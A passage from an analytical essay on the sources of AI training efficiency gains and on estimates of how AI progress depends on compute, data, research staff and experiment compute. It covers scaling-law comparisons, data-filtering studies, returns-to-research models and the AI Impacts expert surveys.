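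With 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, the older advice leads to a model with about 50 billion parameters trained on 43 billion tokens, less than one token per parameter. Its loss is 0.53 above the floor by the Chinchilla formula. A model with 3.2 billion parameters and 183 billion tokens reaches the same loss with 3.5 × 10²¹ FLOP, 3.7 times less compute.

This gain grows with compute because the two rules differ more at larger scales. The same calculation gives a gain of about 1.2-fold at 10²⁰ FLOP and 18-fold at 10²⁴ FLOP. The calculation uses the published Chinchilla constants, which Besiroglu and colleagues later corrected. With the corrected constants, the gain at 2023 compute is about 2.4-fold.

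The correction would leave the total gain of 3,360 unchanged, because the researchers measured it by comparing LSTMs with transformers that already had good proportions. They then split that gain into two parts, so a smaller gain from Chinchilla proportions means a larger one from the transformer. It is also unclear how many developers followed the older advice.

### The rate of progress depends on the baseline

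Suppose developers invent nothing new and train the same kind of mixture-of-experts transformer every year, each time with 4.1 times as much compute as the year before. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that the efficiency gain of these models over an LSTM grows about 63% a year, because the two architectures' scaling curves diverge as compute increases. The same models' gain over a dense transformer, which uses all its parameters for every token, stays at a factor of 2.

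Steven Byrnes, in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, concludes that the estimated 8-month halving time is mostly an artifact of this effect. A study that measures progress over time would count the transformer's growing lead over the LSTM as a series of new improvements. "Artifact" is a little strong, because a developer who had kept using LSTMs would need the extra compute, but the saving isn't evidence of a steady flow of inventions.

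Excluding the transformer and Chinchilla's ratio of model size to training data, Byrnes estimates that changes to the core learning algorithm since 2018 have improved efficiency less than 10-fold, or about 30% a year. The estimate includes 2× to 3× for mixture of experts, under 1.5× for several smaller techniques and a guess of 2× for anything left out. It excludes methods for handling long texts, which Byrnes considers important but could not quantify.

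The example's zero growth depends on assuming that mixture of experts gives a constant 2-fold gain. *Towards Greater Leverage* (2025), a study of more than 300 models, found a gain of over 7-fold for a model with 17.5 billion parameters. James Tillman, in Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026), cites this result and another that puts the gain at 20-fold. In both studies, the gain grows with compute. If that is right, the example's models would also show progress against dense transformers, and the share of the total from scale-dependent changes would rise above 88%.

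### How far the extrapolation can be trusted

The largest LSTM took about 10¹⁷ FLOP to train, so the 2023 figures extrapolate the LSTM curve by five orders of magnitude. Over that distance, small errors in the exponents greatly change the estimated gain. When Gundlach and colleagues varied the difference between the two exponents by 25% in each direction, keeping the fitted loss at 10¹⁶ FLOP fixed, the total gain ranged from 485-fold to 35,860-fold. Scale-dependent changes made up most of the gain across that range, so that conclusion is more certain than the size of the gain.

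The estimate has also changed between versions of the paper. The ICML conference abstract gives 6,930-fold, and an earlier version gave over 20,000-fold at 10²³ FLOP. The higher compute level explains only part of the gap between the 20,000-fold figure and the current estimate. If the current estimate rises 2.4-fold with each tenfold increase in compute, it would be about 7,000-fold at 10²³ FLOP.

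The LSTM's exponent is the weakest part of the evidence. The transformer's exponent is close to what Porian and colleagues found in their tuned runs, but LSTMs have had no comparable study in language modeling. Poorly tuned small models distorted the scaling law of Kaplan and colleagues, and the same could have happened here. Gundlach and colleagues tuned the learning rate separately for each type of model and checked that a two-layer LSTM did worse than their single-layer one, but they acknowledge that more thorough tuning might improve the LSTM's scaling. All their models processed passages of only 128 tokens, which may hide differences that appear in longer text.

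The study covers nothing after 2023, so it leaves out reasoning models, and it includes no experiments on data. Anson Ho, in Epoch AI's *the least understood driver of ai progress*, finds scale-dependence plausible but doesn't want to rely too heavily on one paper. Ho's best guess is that efficiency improves 10× a year, which would make DeepSeek-V3 about a million times as efficient as GPT-2, although Ho notes that their designs don't look that different. Ho thinks scale-dependence and better data both play an important role, but isn't sure either fits the numbers. Better data can explain why capabilities kept improving during a recent year in which training compute grew little, which scale-dependence can't easily explain.

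### Better data as the main source

In *DataComp-LM*, Li, Fang and colleagues (2024) isolated the effect of data quality by keeping the model and training method fixed and changing only the training text. They ran 416 experiments with text from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and scored the models on 22 tasks, on a scale where 0 is guessing and 100 is perfect. Models with 7 billion parameters, trained on 138 billion tokens from each of four well-known datasets, scored 34 to 37. The same model scored 44 when trained on the researchers' dataset, DCLM-Baseline.

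Most of the improvement came from a simple classifier that scores each web page. The researchers trained it to recognize text that resembles instructions with answers, or posts from a Reddit forum where people explain things in plain language. They kept the 10% of pages with the highest scores. A model's MMLU score ranged from 35% to 44% depending on which version of the classifier they used.

| Model | Training tokens | MMLU score |
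|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 2 trillion | 46% |
| 7B model on DCLM-Baseline | 0.28 trillion | 51% |
| 7B model on DCLM-Baseline, plus code and mathematics | 2.6 trillion | 64% |
| Llama 3 8B | 15 trillion | 66% |

The second model used 7 times less compute than Llama 2 7B and scored 5 points higher. The third used 6.6 times less than Llama 3 8B and scored within 3 points of it. The comparison with Llama 3 exaggerates the value of the data, because Meta trained that model on nearly 1,900 tokens per parameter. By the corrected Chinchilla formula, cutting its tokens from 15 trillion to 2.6 trillion would raise its loss by only 1.4%, even with the same kind of text.

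Gundlach and colleagues put the gain from data at no more than 3-fold, because most older web datasets in these experiments differed by no more than that. A filter that favors questions and answers may also help more on tests than in general. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto, 2026) cites earlier work in which such filters improved benchmark scores but not the loss on high-quality text. Leaked test questions don't seem to explain the gain, since deleting the MMLU questions and answer options found in the training text did not lower the score.

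Beren Millidge argues in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) that most gains credited to algorithms come from better training data. Alibaba's Qwen3 has nearly the same architecture and training setup as Llama 2 but performs far better. Millidge attributes most of the difference to training text, which for Qwen3 included large amounts of synthetic mathematics, code and multiple-choice questions. Millidge also notes that Scale AI and Surge AI, which supply labeled data to AI companies, each had revenue of around $1 billion. Qwen3's dataset is both larger and better, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of quality. Millidge also says the argument is based on experience rather than detailed evidence.

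Synthetic text and distillation could also explain some of the savings, although Ho notes that studies that tried to exclude them still found rapid progress. Distillation requires a stronger model to learn from, so it can't improve the most capable model.

The cost of matching GPT-2 gives a rough check on all these categories. Nanochat, a small open-source project by the researcher Andrej Karpathy, matched GPT-2's score on 22 tasks for $73, compared with about $43,000 in 2019. Byrnes suggests that this 600-fold fall could consist of 6× from cheaper hardware, 5× from learning algorithms, 2.5× from optimizing code for the hardware and 8× from better data. These factors are guesses that multiply to the right total, but they show that the saving doesn't require a huge gain from algorithms.

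### Crossing seven datasets with seven model recipes

To test directly where the efficiency gains come from, Millidge proposed training old and new model designs on old and new datasets with the same compute. Patel and Han ran an experiment of this kind in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (2026). They chose one open model recipe and one public dataset for each year from 2019 to 2025 and trained models with different combinations of the two, using 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁹ FLOP. The recipes range from GPT-2 to OLMo-2, and the datasets range from OpenWebText, about 9 billion tokens from pages linked on Reddit, to UltraFineWeb, which is much larger and more carefully filtered.

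Loss isn't comparable between models trained on different text, so Patel and Han compared models by their average score on ten fairly easy benchmarks. They tuned the learning rate and looked for the best model size at each compute budget.

| Source of the gain | 2019 to 2025, at 10¹⁹ FLOP | Per year (± one standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|
| Data | 12.0× | 1.51× (1.45 to 1.57) |
| Model recipe | 3.7× | 1.24× (1.19 to 1.29) |
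| Both together | about 15× | 1.57× (1.49 to 1.65) |

On a logarithmic scale, data accounts for about two thirds of the sum of the separate gains from the recipe and the data. Patel and Han consider the two gains mostly independent, because adding one effect for the recipe and one for the data explains 88% of the variation in benchmark scores. The compute savings overlap much more than this suggests. If the savings multiplied, the total would be 44-fold, but the measured joint rate implies only about 15-fold. Gundlach and colleagues found a similar shortfall when they combined techniques.

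The experiment starts with GPT-2, which was already a transformer, so it doesn't measure the gain from switching from LSTMs to transformers, the largest item in the scale-dependence account. The two findings are therefore compatible, because the transformer may account for most of the gain over LSTMs even if most of the gain over early transformers comes from data.

The result also depends on the test. A 2020 dataset called the Pile did worse than OpenWebText, probably because its scientific papers, code and legal documents don't help much with simple questions in English. The Pile could beat OpenWebText on a coding benchmark. Patel and Han caution that compute efficiency isn't the main value of model research. Many innovations made large training runs stable or affordable, which an experiment with small models can't show.

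### Whether data gains last at larger scales

Better filtering may save less compute as models grow. Mohri and colleagues trained models with 15 million to 7 billion parameters on samples of Common Crawl and on filtered versions of the same samples. The unfiltered text gave the worst results when compute was low, but the best results when models had at least 330 million parameters and were trained for long enough.

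Strict filters leave so little text that a long training run has to repeat it many times. RefinedWeb's filters keep 13% of the original tokens, and DCLM-Baseline's keep about 2%. *Scaling Laws for Data Filtering* (2024) found that, for models trained on images and captions, keeping only the best 10% to 20% of the data worked best in short runs, but keeping more worked better when training was 20 times longer.

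Large models can also learn from poor text. Mohri and colleagues added web pages with shuffled words to the training data, and models with 330 million parameters eventually did better with most of the resulting mixtures than without the shuffled pages. A shuffled page still shows which words appear together.

For a pool of 240 trillion tokens, they predict that unfiltered text could become the best choice at around 10³⁰ FLOP. That is 2,000 times the compute of the largest known training run, so filtering probably still helps at the frontier. But its advantage should shrink well before that point, so the 12-fold gain from data at 10¹⁹ FLOP is probably too high for the largest models. This conclusion doesn't apply to new text from experts or well-made synthetic text, which neither experiment tested.

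### If compute growth stopped

The scale-dependence of efficiency gains affects how much of the past improvement would have happened without growth in compute. It doesn't make a modern transformer more sensitive to compute than its own scaling law implies.

If compute grows by 0.7 orders of magnitude a year, the fitted exponents imply that the transformer's lead over the LSTM grows by roughly 0.27 orders a year, or 60% of the 0.45 usually attributed to algorithms. If compute stopped growing, measured algorithmic progress would slow from about 2.8× a year to 1.5×. If compute growth halved, effective compute would grow about 42% more slowly, which is between the 30% calculated earlier for constant algorithmic progress and the 50% for halved algorithmic progress. These are rough estimates that combine results from different studies, but Patel and Han found a similar rate of 1.57× a year at fixed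 compute.

Tillman reached a similar answer using an earlier version of the scale-dependence study. With the actual growth in compute, efficiency doubled about every 7 months from 2017 to 2025. With compute fixed at 10¹⁸ FLOP, it would have doubled about every 13 months, and almost all of that gain would still have come from the switch to transformers. In the study's current version, the changes other than transformers and Chinchilla proportions amount to a 2.6-fold gain over six years, or 17% a year. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) likewise suggests that algorithmic progress might be half as fast with constant training compute.

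A freeze could also make new scale-dependent methods harder to find, because they may look useless in small experiments. In *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, Josephson (2025) reports an objection from the researcher Tom Davidson that it may be possible to extrapolate from small tests, and that algorithmic progress hasn't slowed even though fewer training runs are at the frontier. Josephson replies that a "small" experiment at a leading lab may now use hundreds of advanced chips. Under a freeze, labs would keep those chips, so they could still run such experiments but could not test whether a method helps at the next scale.

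Past rates may also be a poor guide to what researchers could find at today's compute levels. Tillman argues that each new level of compute may make a different set of methods worthwhile. A lab whose compute was frozen at a very high level might therefore have more left to discover than the slow progress in small models suggests.

If better data is the main source of efficiency, progress depends less directly on growth in compute. If compute stopped growing, labs could still filter text, pay experts and build practice tasks for reinforcement learning. Much of the testing takes little compute. In experiments by Li and colleagues, the ranking of datasets for models with 412 million parameters was a good guide to their ranking for models 17 times larger. Filtering would also keep its advantage, which shrinks only as compute grows.

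Progress from better data has limits too. Most of the datasets that Patel and Han compared are selections from the same web archive, and filtering can only improve a fixed stock of text so much. Forethought expects data quality to become harder to improve once it reaches the level of the best human work, because developers would then have to create better examples instead of collecting existing ones. Creating them with AI takes compute, so a freeze on compute would eventually slow progress in data too.

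## Estimates of what research effort contributes

Scaling laws contain no term for the research that found better architectures, training settings and datasets. To estimate what AI developers would lose if they did half as much research, economists use a formula from economic growth theory. Whitfill and colleagues used a version of it in their model of time horizons. They counted only experiment compute as research effort and assumed that further gains get harder to find.

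Most of these estimates come from a debate about whether AI systems that do AI research could keep speeding up their own progress, but they also measure how sensitive progress is to research effort in general.

### The research formula

Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, start from an equation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995:

(1/A) × dA/dt = θ × A^(−β) × I^λ

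A is efficiency, so the left side is its growth rate. I is the current research effort, such as the number of researchers, and θ is a constant. The exponent λ is below 1 if researchers working at the same time duplicate some of each other's work. The exponent β is above 0 if improvements get harder to find as efficiency rises.

The ratio r = λ/β measures the returns to research effort. When cumulative effort doubles, efficiency rises by a factor of 2^r. The table shows how much halving effort would reduce progress. The one-year column assumes that effort had been growing 2.3× a year and that researchers never duplicate work.

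| r | Loss of efficiency with half the effort all along | Loss after one year of half the effort | Compute needed to make up for half the effort all along |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 29% | 16% | 1.4× |
| 1 | 50% | 29% | 2× |
| 2 | 75% | 49% | 4× |

If r is 1, having half the research effort all along reduces AI progress as much as having half the training compute. A recent cut in research effort reduces progress less, because developers keep the results of earlier research.

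If research effort has grown steadily, a field with half as much effort always lags by the time effort takes to double, whatever the value of r. At 2.3× a year, the growth rate of OpenAI's staff since late 2022, the lag is about 10 months. A higher r makes the loss larger because efficiency improves more in those 10 months. Halving the growth rate of effort would eventually halve the growth rate of efficiency too, regardless of r.

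Halving research effort immediately slows progress to 2^(−λ) of its previous rate, which is 50% if λ is 1 and 76% if λ is 0.4. If effort then grows at its old rate again, the rate of progress gradually recovers, because the field has used up fewer of the easier ideas than it would have without the cut.

### Estimates of r

Estimating r requires data on both efficiency and effort over time. The best data come from Stockfish, an open-source chess engine whose developers measure how each update affects its playing strength. Erdil and colleagues converted 255 of these measurements, from 2013 to 2024, into savings in computing time. They measured effort by the number of tests developers ran each day on proposed changes. They estimated a λ of 0.39, a β of 0.48 and an r of 0.83 (standard error 0.15).

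The tests are computer runs, so this r describes the returns to experiments more than to people. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* gives more weight to the chess estimate than to the estimates for other kinds of software, where the only measure of output was an average rate of progress over several years. For these other kinds of software, Erdil and colleagues measured effort by the number of people publishing papers in the field.

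*The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) uses numbers of papers to make an estimate for language models and a new one for image recognition, and makes a separate estimate from OpenAI's staff and spending on compute. The newest estimate, in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026), concerns the compute needed to run models rather than train them. It compares efficiency progress of about 2.5× a year, the average of four estimates, with staff growth of about 2.4× a year at leading labs.

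| Source | Field | Measure of effort | r | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil and colleagues | Chess engine | Tests | 0.83 | 0.5 to 1.1 (95%) |
| Erdil and colleagues | Image recognition | Authors | 1.4 | 0.8 to 2.4 (90%) |
| Erdil and colleagues | Reinforcement learning, data efficiency | Authors | 1.6 | 0.5 to 3.7 (90%) |
| Erdil and colleagues | Logic-puzzle (SAT) solvers | Authors | 3.5 | 1.3 to 6.9 (90%) |
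| Erdil and colleagues | Linear programming | Authors | 1.1 | 0.2 to 3.1 (90%) |
| Ho and Whitfill | Image recognition | Papers | 1.3 | 0.7 to 2.1 (90%) |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | Papers | 1.9 | 1.1 to 3.2 (90%) |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | OpenAI's staff and compute | 0.96 | none |
| Tadepalli | Running language models | Lab staff | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.5 (95%) |

Tadepalli's interval means that if research effort had been half as large throughout, efficiency would have been 27% to 83% lower. The interval is wide mostly because estimates of how fast efficiency has improved differ, whereas estimates of staff growth are fairly similar.

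*Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025) reviewed the 2024 estimates and added a rough one for algorithms in general. The typical class of algorithm improved 28% a year on large problems, while the number of US programmers and computer science graduates grew about 7% a year, which implies an r of about 4. Eth and Davidson also argued that most estimates are too low because they leave out gains from post-training and from entirely new abilities. Counting either one might double r. Their best guess was that r is between 1 and 4, but this relies heavily on judgment.

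### Why the estimates are fragile

The estimate from OpenAI's data and Tadepalli's estimate both divide the growth rate of efficiency by the growth rate of effort. This gives the right value of r only if efficiency and effort have both grown at constant rates for long enough. In the chess data, efficiency grew 55% a year and tests 23% a year, so this method gives 2.4, nearly three times the value from the full fit. For AI labs, the ratio may instead be too low, because their staff has grown unusually fast since ChatGPT's release and efficiency growth may not yet reflect this.

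It is also hard to show that research effort raises efficiency when both grow smoothly. Erdil and colleagues refitted a well-known dataset on US productivity and the number of American researchers, which rose almost in parallel from 1948 to 2014. They estimated an r of about 0.25 but could not rule out that the number of researchers had no effect. An effect is detectable in the chess data because the amount of testing rose and fell more irregularly. But developers may have run more tests when improvements seemed close, which would bias the estimate.

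Estimates of r also depend on whose research is counted as effort. Language models have benefited from ideas in other fields, such as residual connections, which came from image recognition and let information skip layers of a network. Counting only language papers omits that work, as counting only OpenAI's staff omits academic research. Ho and Whitfill think a broader measure would probably have grown more slowly. The same progress would then have come from fewer doublings of effort, so r would be higher.

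### Compute as an input to research

Researchers need compute to find out whether their ideas work. Alex Paino, who helped pre-train GPT-4.5, has said that many innovations look good at small scale but not at large scale. Methods can also be useful only at large scale. Anson Ho suggests in Epoch AI's newsletter that training GPT-2 to reason would have been a waste of time, although the same method matters greatly for models like GPT-5.

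Some innovations don't need large experiments. Eth and Davidson point out that OpenAI predicted some of GPT-4's properties from models trained with less than a thousandth of its compute. Better prompts, and software that lets a model use tools, also take little compute to develop. More efficient algorithms reduce the compute each experiment needs, though labs may use what they save to run larger experiments. Eth and Davidson still lowered their best guess for r to between 0.5 and 2 for a world in which compute stays fixed, partly because researchers would lose the easy gains that come with each new scale.

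Ho and Whitfill included compute directly, by treating research effort as a combination of experiment compute K and labor L:

effort = K^0.67 × L^0.33

The exponent on compute is its share of research spending, estimated at 59% to 75%, because a cost-minimizing lab in a competitive market would divide its spending between compute and staff in proportion to their exponents. OpenAI's compute spending grew about 3.7× a year and its staff 2.3×, so research effort grew about 3.2× a year. Training efficiency grew about 3× a year. Dividing the logarithm of efficiency growth by the logarithm of effort growth gives the r of 0.96 in the table, which is nearly the same as the 0.95 in Whitfill and colleagues' model.

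With these figures, efficiency would have been 20% lower with half the staff throughout, 36% lower with half the experiment compute, and 48% lower with half of both. The returns to staff are about 0.32, a third of the total. Estimates that count only staff can therefore overstate staff's contribution, because experiment compute was growing at the same time.

*Progress in Artificial Intelligence and its Determinants* (Douglas and Verstyuk, 2025) uses the same reasoning about spending but gets an exponent of only 0.20 for compute and 0.80 for researchers. By its formula, halving compute would cut research output by 13%, and halving the number of researchers would cut it by 43%. The exponents come from payroll's share of spending at US research and development organizations of all kinds, which spend mostly on people. The paper also measures output differently, with measures that include papers,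 patents and an index of benchmark results. The exponent of 0.67 is probably more accurate for a frontier lab, but it is a guess based on one company's recent spending.

### Whether researchers and compute can replace each other

A lab that loses compute might make up for some of the loss by designing its experiments more carefully. How well this works depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, in a more general formula for research effort:

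effort = (γK^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−γ)L^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

Here γ sets the relative importance of compute. When σ is 0, a lab needs researchers and compute in fixed proportions, so extra researchers are useless without extra compute. When σ is 1, the formula becomes the kind that Ho and Whitfill used. When σ is above 1, either input can largely replace the other. In the table, both inputs start with equal importance.

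| Change | σ = 0 | σ = 1 | σ = 2.58 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half the compute | 50% of the effort | 71% | 73% |
| A tenth of the compute | 10% | 32% | 46% |
| Ten times the researchers | 100% | 316% | 461% |

If compute halves, it makes almost no difference whether σ is 1 or 2.58. The value matters more for large changes, or if σ is close to 0.

*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) estimated σ from 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. When compute becomes cheaper relative to wages, a lab that minimizes its costs buys more compute per employee, and σ measures how strongly it responds. The estimate was 2.58 (standard error 0.34), which suggests that researchers and compute can easily replace each other.

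In another version, Whitfill and Wu assumed that useful experiments must grow along with the largest models. They replaced research compute with the number of frontier-sized experiments it could support, calculated as research compute divided by training compute. The estimate of σ fell to −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18. The model does not allow negative values, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from 0, the value at which the two inputs cannot replace each other at all.

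The two versions disagree because the price of an arithmetic operation fell relative to wages while the price of a frontier-sized experiment rose. In both, labs spent a growing share of their research budget on compute. If research depends on the number of operations, labs shifted their spending toward an input that was getting cheaper, as they would if it could replace labor. If it depends on the number of frontier-sized experiments, the growing share went to an input that was getting more expensive, as it would if labs had no good alternative.

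Neither estimate is strong. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly data on research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on a report about OpenAI's spending in 2024. The number of frontier-sized experiments is therefore constant in their data, and they warn that this could make the second estimate badly wrong. The first estimate falls to 0.89 when they calculate compute prices differently and to 1.49 when they use only the years since 2020.

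If a lab can learn as much from a run with a thousandth of the frontier's compute as from a full-size one, it can run a thousand times as many experiments. But if the necessary fraction stays at a thousandth, the experiments have to grow with the frontier. Compute would become less of a constraint only if researchers got better at predicting large runs from small ones, and so could use a smaller fraction. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, consider the evidence mixed, since some predictions from very small runs already work. Ho and Whitfill propose a direct test, which would randomly assign compute budgets to researchers and compare how much they discover.

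### Gains that came from larger training runs

Anson Ho identifies another flaw in all the estimates for AI. They assume that efficiency gains come from research effort, or from effort and experiment compute. But some methods save more compute in larger models, so measured efficiency can rise simply because training runs grow. Attributing this rise to research makes the estimates of r too high.

The error could be large. By the calculation in the previous section, algorithmic progress would slow from 2.8× to 1.5× a year if training compute stopped growing. Using 1.5× in the OpenAI calculation lowers r from 0.96 to 0.35. Ho also sees a reason to raise the estimates, which use an older figure of 3× a year for efficiency progress. Ho's best guess is 10×, which alone would raise r to 2.0. Removing the same scale-dependent gains, about 0.27 orders of magnitude a year, would then lower it to 1.5.

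| Assumption about efficiency progress | r | Loss with half the staff | Loss with half the experiment compute | Loss with half of both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3× a year, all from research | 0.96 | 20% | 36% | 48% |
| 3× a year, without scale-dependent gains | 0.35 | 8% | 15% | 22% |
| 10× a year, all from research | 2.0 | 37% | 60% | 75% |
| 10× a year, without scale-dependent gains | 1.5 | 28% | 49% | 64% |

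These figures are rough because they combine results from different studies and keep the exponents of 0.67 and 0.33. In every row, halving experiment compute reduces progress more than halving staff does, but this follows from the exponents. Douglas and Verstyuk's exponents would reverse the order.

Removing scale-dependent gains is appropriate for estimating what research adds when training compute is fixed. But it understates what research contributed in the past, because growth in compute could increase the transformer's advantage only after researchers had invented it. If halving research effort had delayed that invention, the loss would have been greater for large training runs than for small ones. Ho also notes that the correction may apply less to gains from better data.

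## What surveys of researchers and forecasters say

The estimates so far combine measurements with a formula or model. The AI Impacts questions about having half as much of an input rely instead on researchers' judgment. These questions are a small part of the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), which is mainly about when AI will reach various milestones and what effects it will have.

Researchers may know things that no dataset records, such as which ideas a lab dropped because it had too few chips to test them. But their survey answers are quick guesses about how the past might have gone differently, and some respondents seem to have misunderstood the questions.

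### Who answered

AI Impacts has published results from three rounds of its survey of AI researchers. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) covers the first, which went to researchers who had published at the leading machine learning conferences NeurIPS (then called NIPS) and ICML. The 2023 round added three more conferences and a journal.

| | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where respondents had published | NeurIPS, ICML | NeurIPS, ICML | NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR, AAAI, IJCAI, JMLR |
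| Researchers contacted | 1,634 | about 4,271 | 18,459 |
| Responses | 352 | 738 | 2,778 |
| Response rate | 21% | 17% | 15% |

AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) describes a pilot study that tested whether payment would raise the response rate. AI Impacts offered $50 to about 1,000 researchers and no payment to another 1,000. The response rate was higher in the group offered payment, so AI Impacts extended the offer to everyone. In 2023, 95% of respondents finished the survey, compared with 73% in 2022.

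To keep the survey short, AI Impacts gave each person a random subset of the questions, so far fewer people answered the questions about inputs than took the survey. In 2016, each person who reached the part on inputs saw three of its five questions. Those five questions received 333 answers in total, so about 111 people answered them.

With response rates this low, the people who replied could differ from those who didn't. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, who published the journal version of the 2023 results in October 2025, checked this by looking up samples of 369 respondents and 589 non-respondents. People in industry were 61% as common among respondents as among non-respondents. Researchers with at least 1,000 citations were 69% as likely to respond as the average person contacted.

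The shortage of industry researchers among respondents probably biases the results only slightly. If 30% of non-respondents worked in industry, and industry researchers' answers were 20 percentage points higher than everyone else's, the survey's average would be only about 2 points too low. A larger problem is that very few respondents work at the leading AI companies, whose staff know the most about what it takes to train a frontier model. The answers therefore mostly reflect the views of the wider research field.

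Adding new conferences in 2023 could also have changed the results. Grace and colleagues found that authors from the old and new venues had similar opinions, but their published comparison covers milestone forecasts, not the questions about inputs.

AI Impacts ran a fourth round of its survey in 2024. It said in October 2025, in an *FAQ* on the survey's methods, that the results were coming soon, and the FAQ was still the newest post on its blog in May 2026. Baobao Zhang and colleagues ran a related survey in 2019, with 524 participants, and published forecasts from it in *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022). They changed the wording of many questions, so AI Impacts considers much of their data not directly comparable with its own.

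### The five questions

AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016) gives the fullest version of the wording. Respondents read in the introduction that "progress in AI capabilities" is an imprecise concept and that they should answer using their own natural understanding of it. Two people with the same beliefs about AI could therefore give different answers, for example if one thought of benchmark scores and the other of commercial usefulness.

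Each question described a change to the past and asked what percentage less progress the respondent would have expected.

| Input | What respondents had to imagine |
|---|---|
| Researcher effort | Half as much effort, such as 500 researchers instead of 1,000, of the same quality |
| Computing hardware | Costs fell by a factor of 5 instead of 20 |
| Training data | Half as much effort put into increasing the size and availability of datasets |
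| Funding | Half as much in academic and industry labs, such as $10 million a year for an average lab instead of $20 million |
| Algorithms | Half as much progress, such as conceptual insights arriving half as often |

The phrase "of the same quality" may make the cut in researchers more severe than a realistic one, because it means the field also loses half of its best researchers. If the field had really been half the size, the missing people might have been mostly those who contributed least.

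The hardware question is the only one about a price. In 2016 it covered "the last 10 years", but its published wording in later rounds is "the last n years". The other four questions cover the past decade, so unless n was 10, respondents in those rounds judged hardware over a different period from the other inputs.

In 2016, the questions also included examples of how to answer. Respondents who thought progress was linear in the number of researchers were to write 50. For hardware, those who thought progress was linear in 1/cost were to write 75, because 1 − 5/20 is 75%. Every question gave 20 as another possible answer.

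The hardware example is slightly wrong. A 20-fold fall in cost raises the computing power a dollar buys from 1 unit to 20, a gain of 19, while a 5-fold fall raises it from 1 unit to 5, a gain of 4. If progress is linear in computing power per dollar, the smaller fall produces 79% less progress. The figure of 75% compares the final levels instead of the gains. If progress is proportional to the logarithm of computing power per dollar, the reduction is 46%. Even respondents who believed that hardware prices alone drove progress could therefore have answered anything from 46% to 79%, depending on how they measured progress.

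AI Impacts prints the 2022 questions without these examples. If respondents in 2022 didn't see the examples, the change in format could explain some of the difference in answers between the two rounds.

### The answers

| Input | 2016 median | Answers in 2016 | 2022 median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher effort | 30% less progress | 71 | 25% less progress |
| Computing hardware | 50% | 64 | 60% |
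| Training data | 40% | 71 | 50% |
| Funding | 40% | 68 | 35% |
| Algorithms | 50% | 59 | 50% |

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024), the preprint on the 2023 round, presents the answers as a box plot instead of a table of medians. Respondents again rated hardware as having the largest effect. They rated researcher effort and algorithms as having the smallest, although algorithms had tied for second place in 2022, little more than a year earlier.

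The 2022 medians add up to 220%, but a total above 100% isn't an error. If progress were proportional to the product of three inputs, halving any one of them would remove 50% of it, and the three answers would add up to 150%. Funding also pays for researchers, chips and datasets, so the inputs overlap. The answers therefore can't be read as shares of the credit for past progress.

Halving funding should harm progress at least as much as halving the number of researchers, as long as labs would otherwise have spent the money sensibly. A lab with half the money could choose to cut only its staff, but it would usually have to cut other things too. The medians are consistent with this in both years, with the one for funding 10 points higher each time.

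The medians for hardware and training data each rose by 10 points from 2016 to 2022, plausibly because respondents were judging different decades. Those surveyed in 2016 were judging a decade that began around 2006, six years before AlexNet, while those surveyed in 2022 had seen rapid growth in compute and datasets over the decade. But the median for funding fell by 5 points, even though higher spending paid for most of the growth in training compute after 2020.

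These changes could also be mostly chance. If the individual answers had a standard deviation of 25 points, which is a guess, a median of 64 answers would have a margin of error of about ±8 points, and the difference between two such medians would have a margin of about ±11 points. On that assumption, the 2016 data can't show whether hardware mattered more than funding, but the 20-point gap between researcher effort and algorithms is probably real.

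### Signs of misunderstanding

Answers about every input varied widely. In 2023, Grace and colleagues also found more answers of 0% and 100% than they expected, and suspected that some respondents had misunderstood the questions. Taken literally, 0% means that the change would have made no difference, and 100% means that AI would not have progressed at all. An answer of 100% is very hard to believe for any of the five inputs, since even half the researchers or funding would have produced some progress.

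Respondents could mistakenly give the amount of progress that would remain instead of the amount lost. Someone who expected the change to make no difference would then write 100, and someone who expected a 25% loss would write 75.

If respondents' true estimates for one input are spread evenly between 0% and 50%, and a fifth of respondents make this mistake, the median rises from 25% to 31% and the mean from 25% to 35%. If the true estimates are instead spread evenly between 50% and 100%, the median falls from 75% to 69%. The mistake therefore makes inputs look more similar than respondents think they are. Medians are the better summary because the mistake changes them less than it changes means.

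The data can't show how common this mistake was. Grace and colleagues removed impossible answers to the milestone questions, such as probabilities that fell over time. They excluded no answers to the 2023 questions about inputs, because any number from 0 to 100 is valid. They have published the anonymized responses, so other researchers could recalculate the medians without the answers of 0% and 100%. This would correct only some of the mistakes, because it would still include people who wrote 75 when they meant 25.

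Another possible shortcut is to answer 50% because the question is about half as much of something. Four of the ten medians from 2016 and 2022 are exactly 50%. Two of these are for algorithms, where 50% is also a reasonable answer for someone who thinks capabilities improve in proportion to progress in algorithms. The questions provide no way to tell whether respondents reasoned their way to 50% or took the shortcut.

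Respondents also had little time to think. In 2022, AI Impacts told them that the whole survey would take about 15 minutes and asked for their current best guesses. To estimate the effect of a smaller fall in hardware prices, a respondent would have to work out how much less compute labs would have bought, whether they would have spent more to make up for it, and how much worse the resulting models would have been. Few people, even experts, can do this reliably in a minute or two.

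### Whether the answers count against cheap computing

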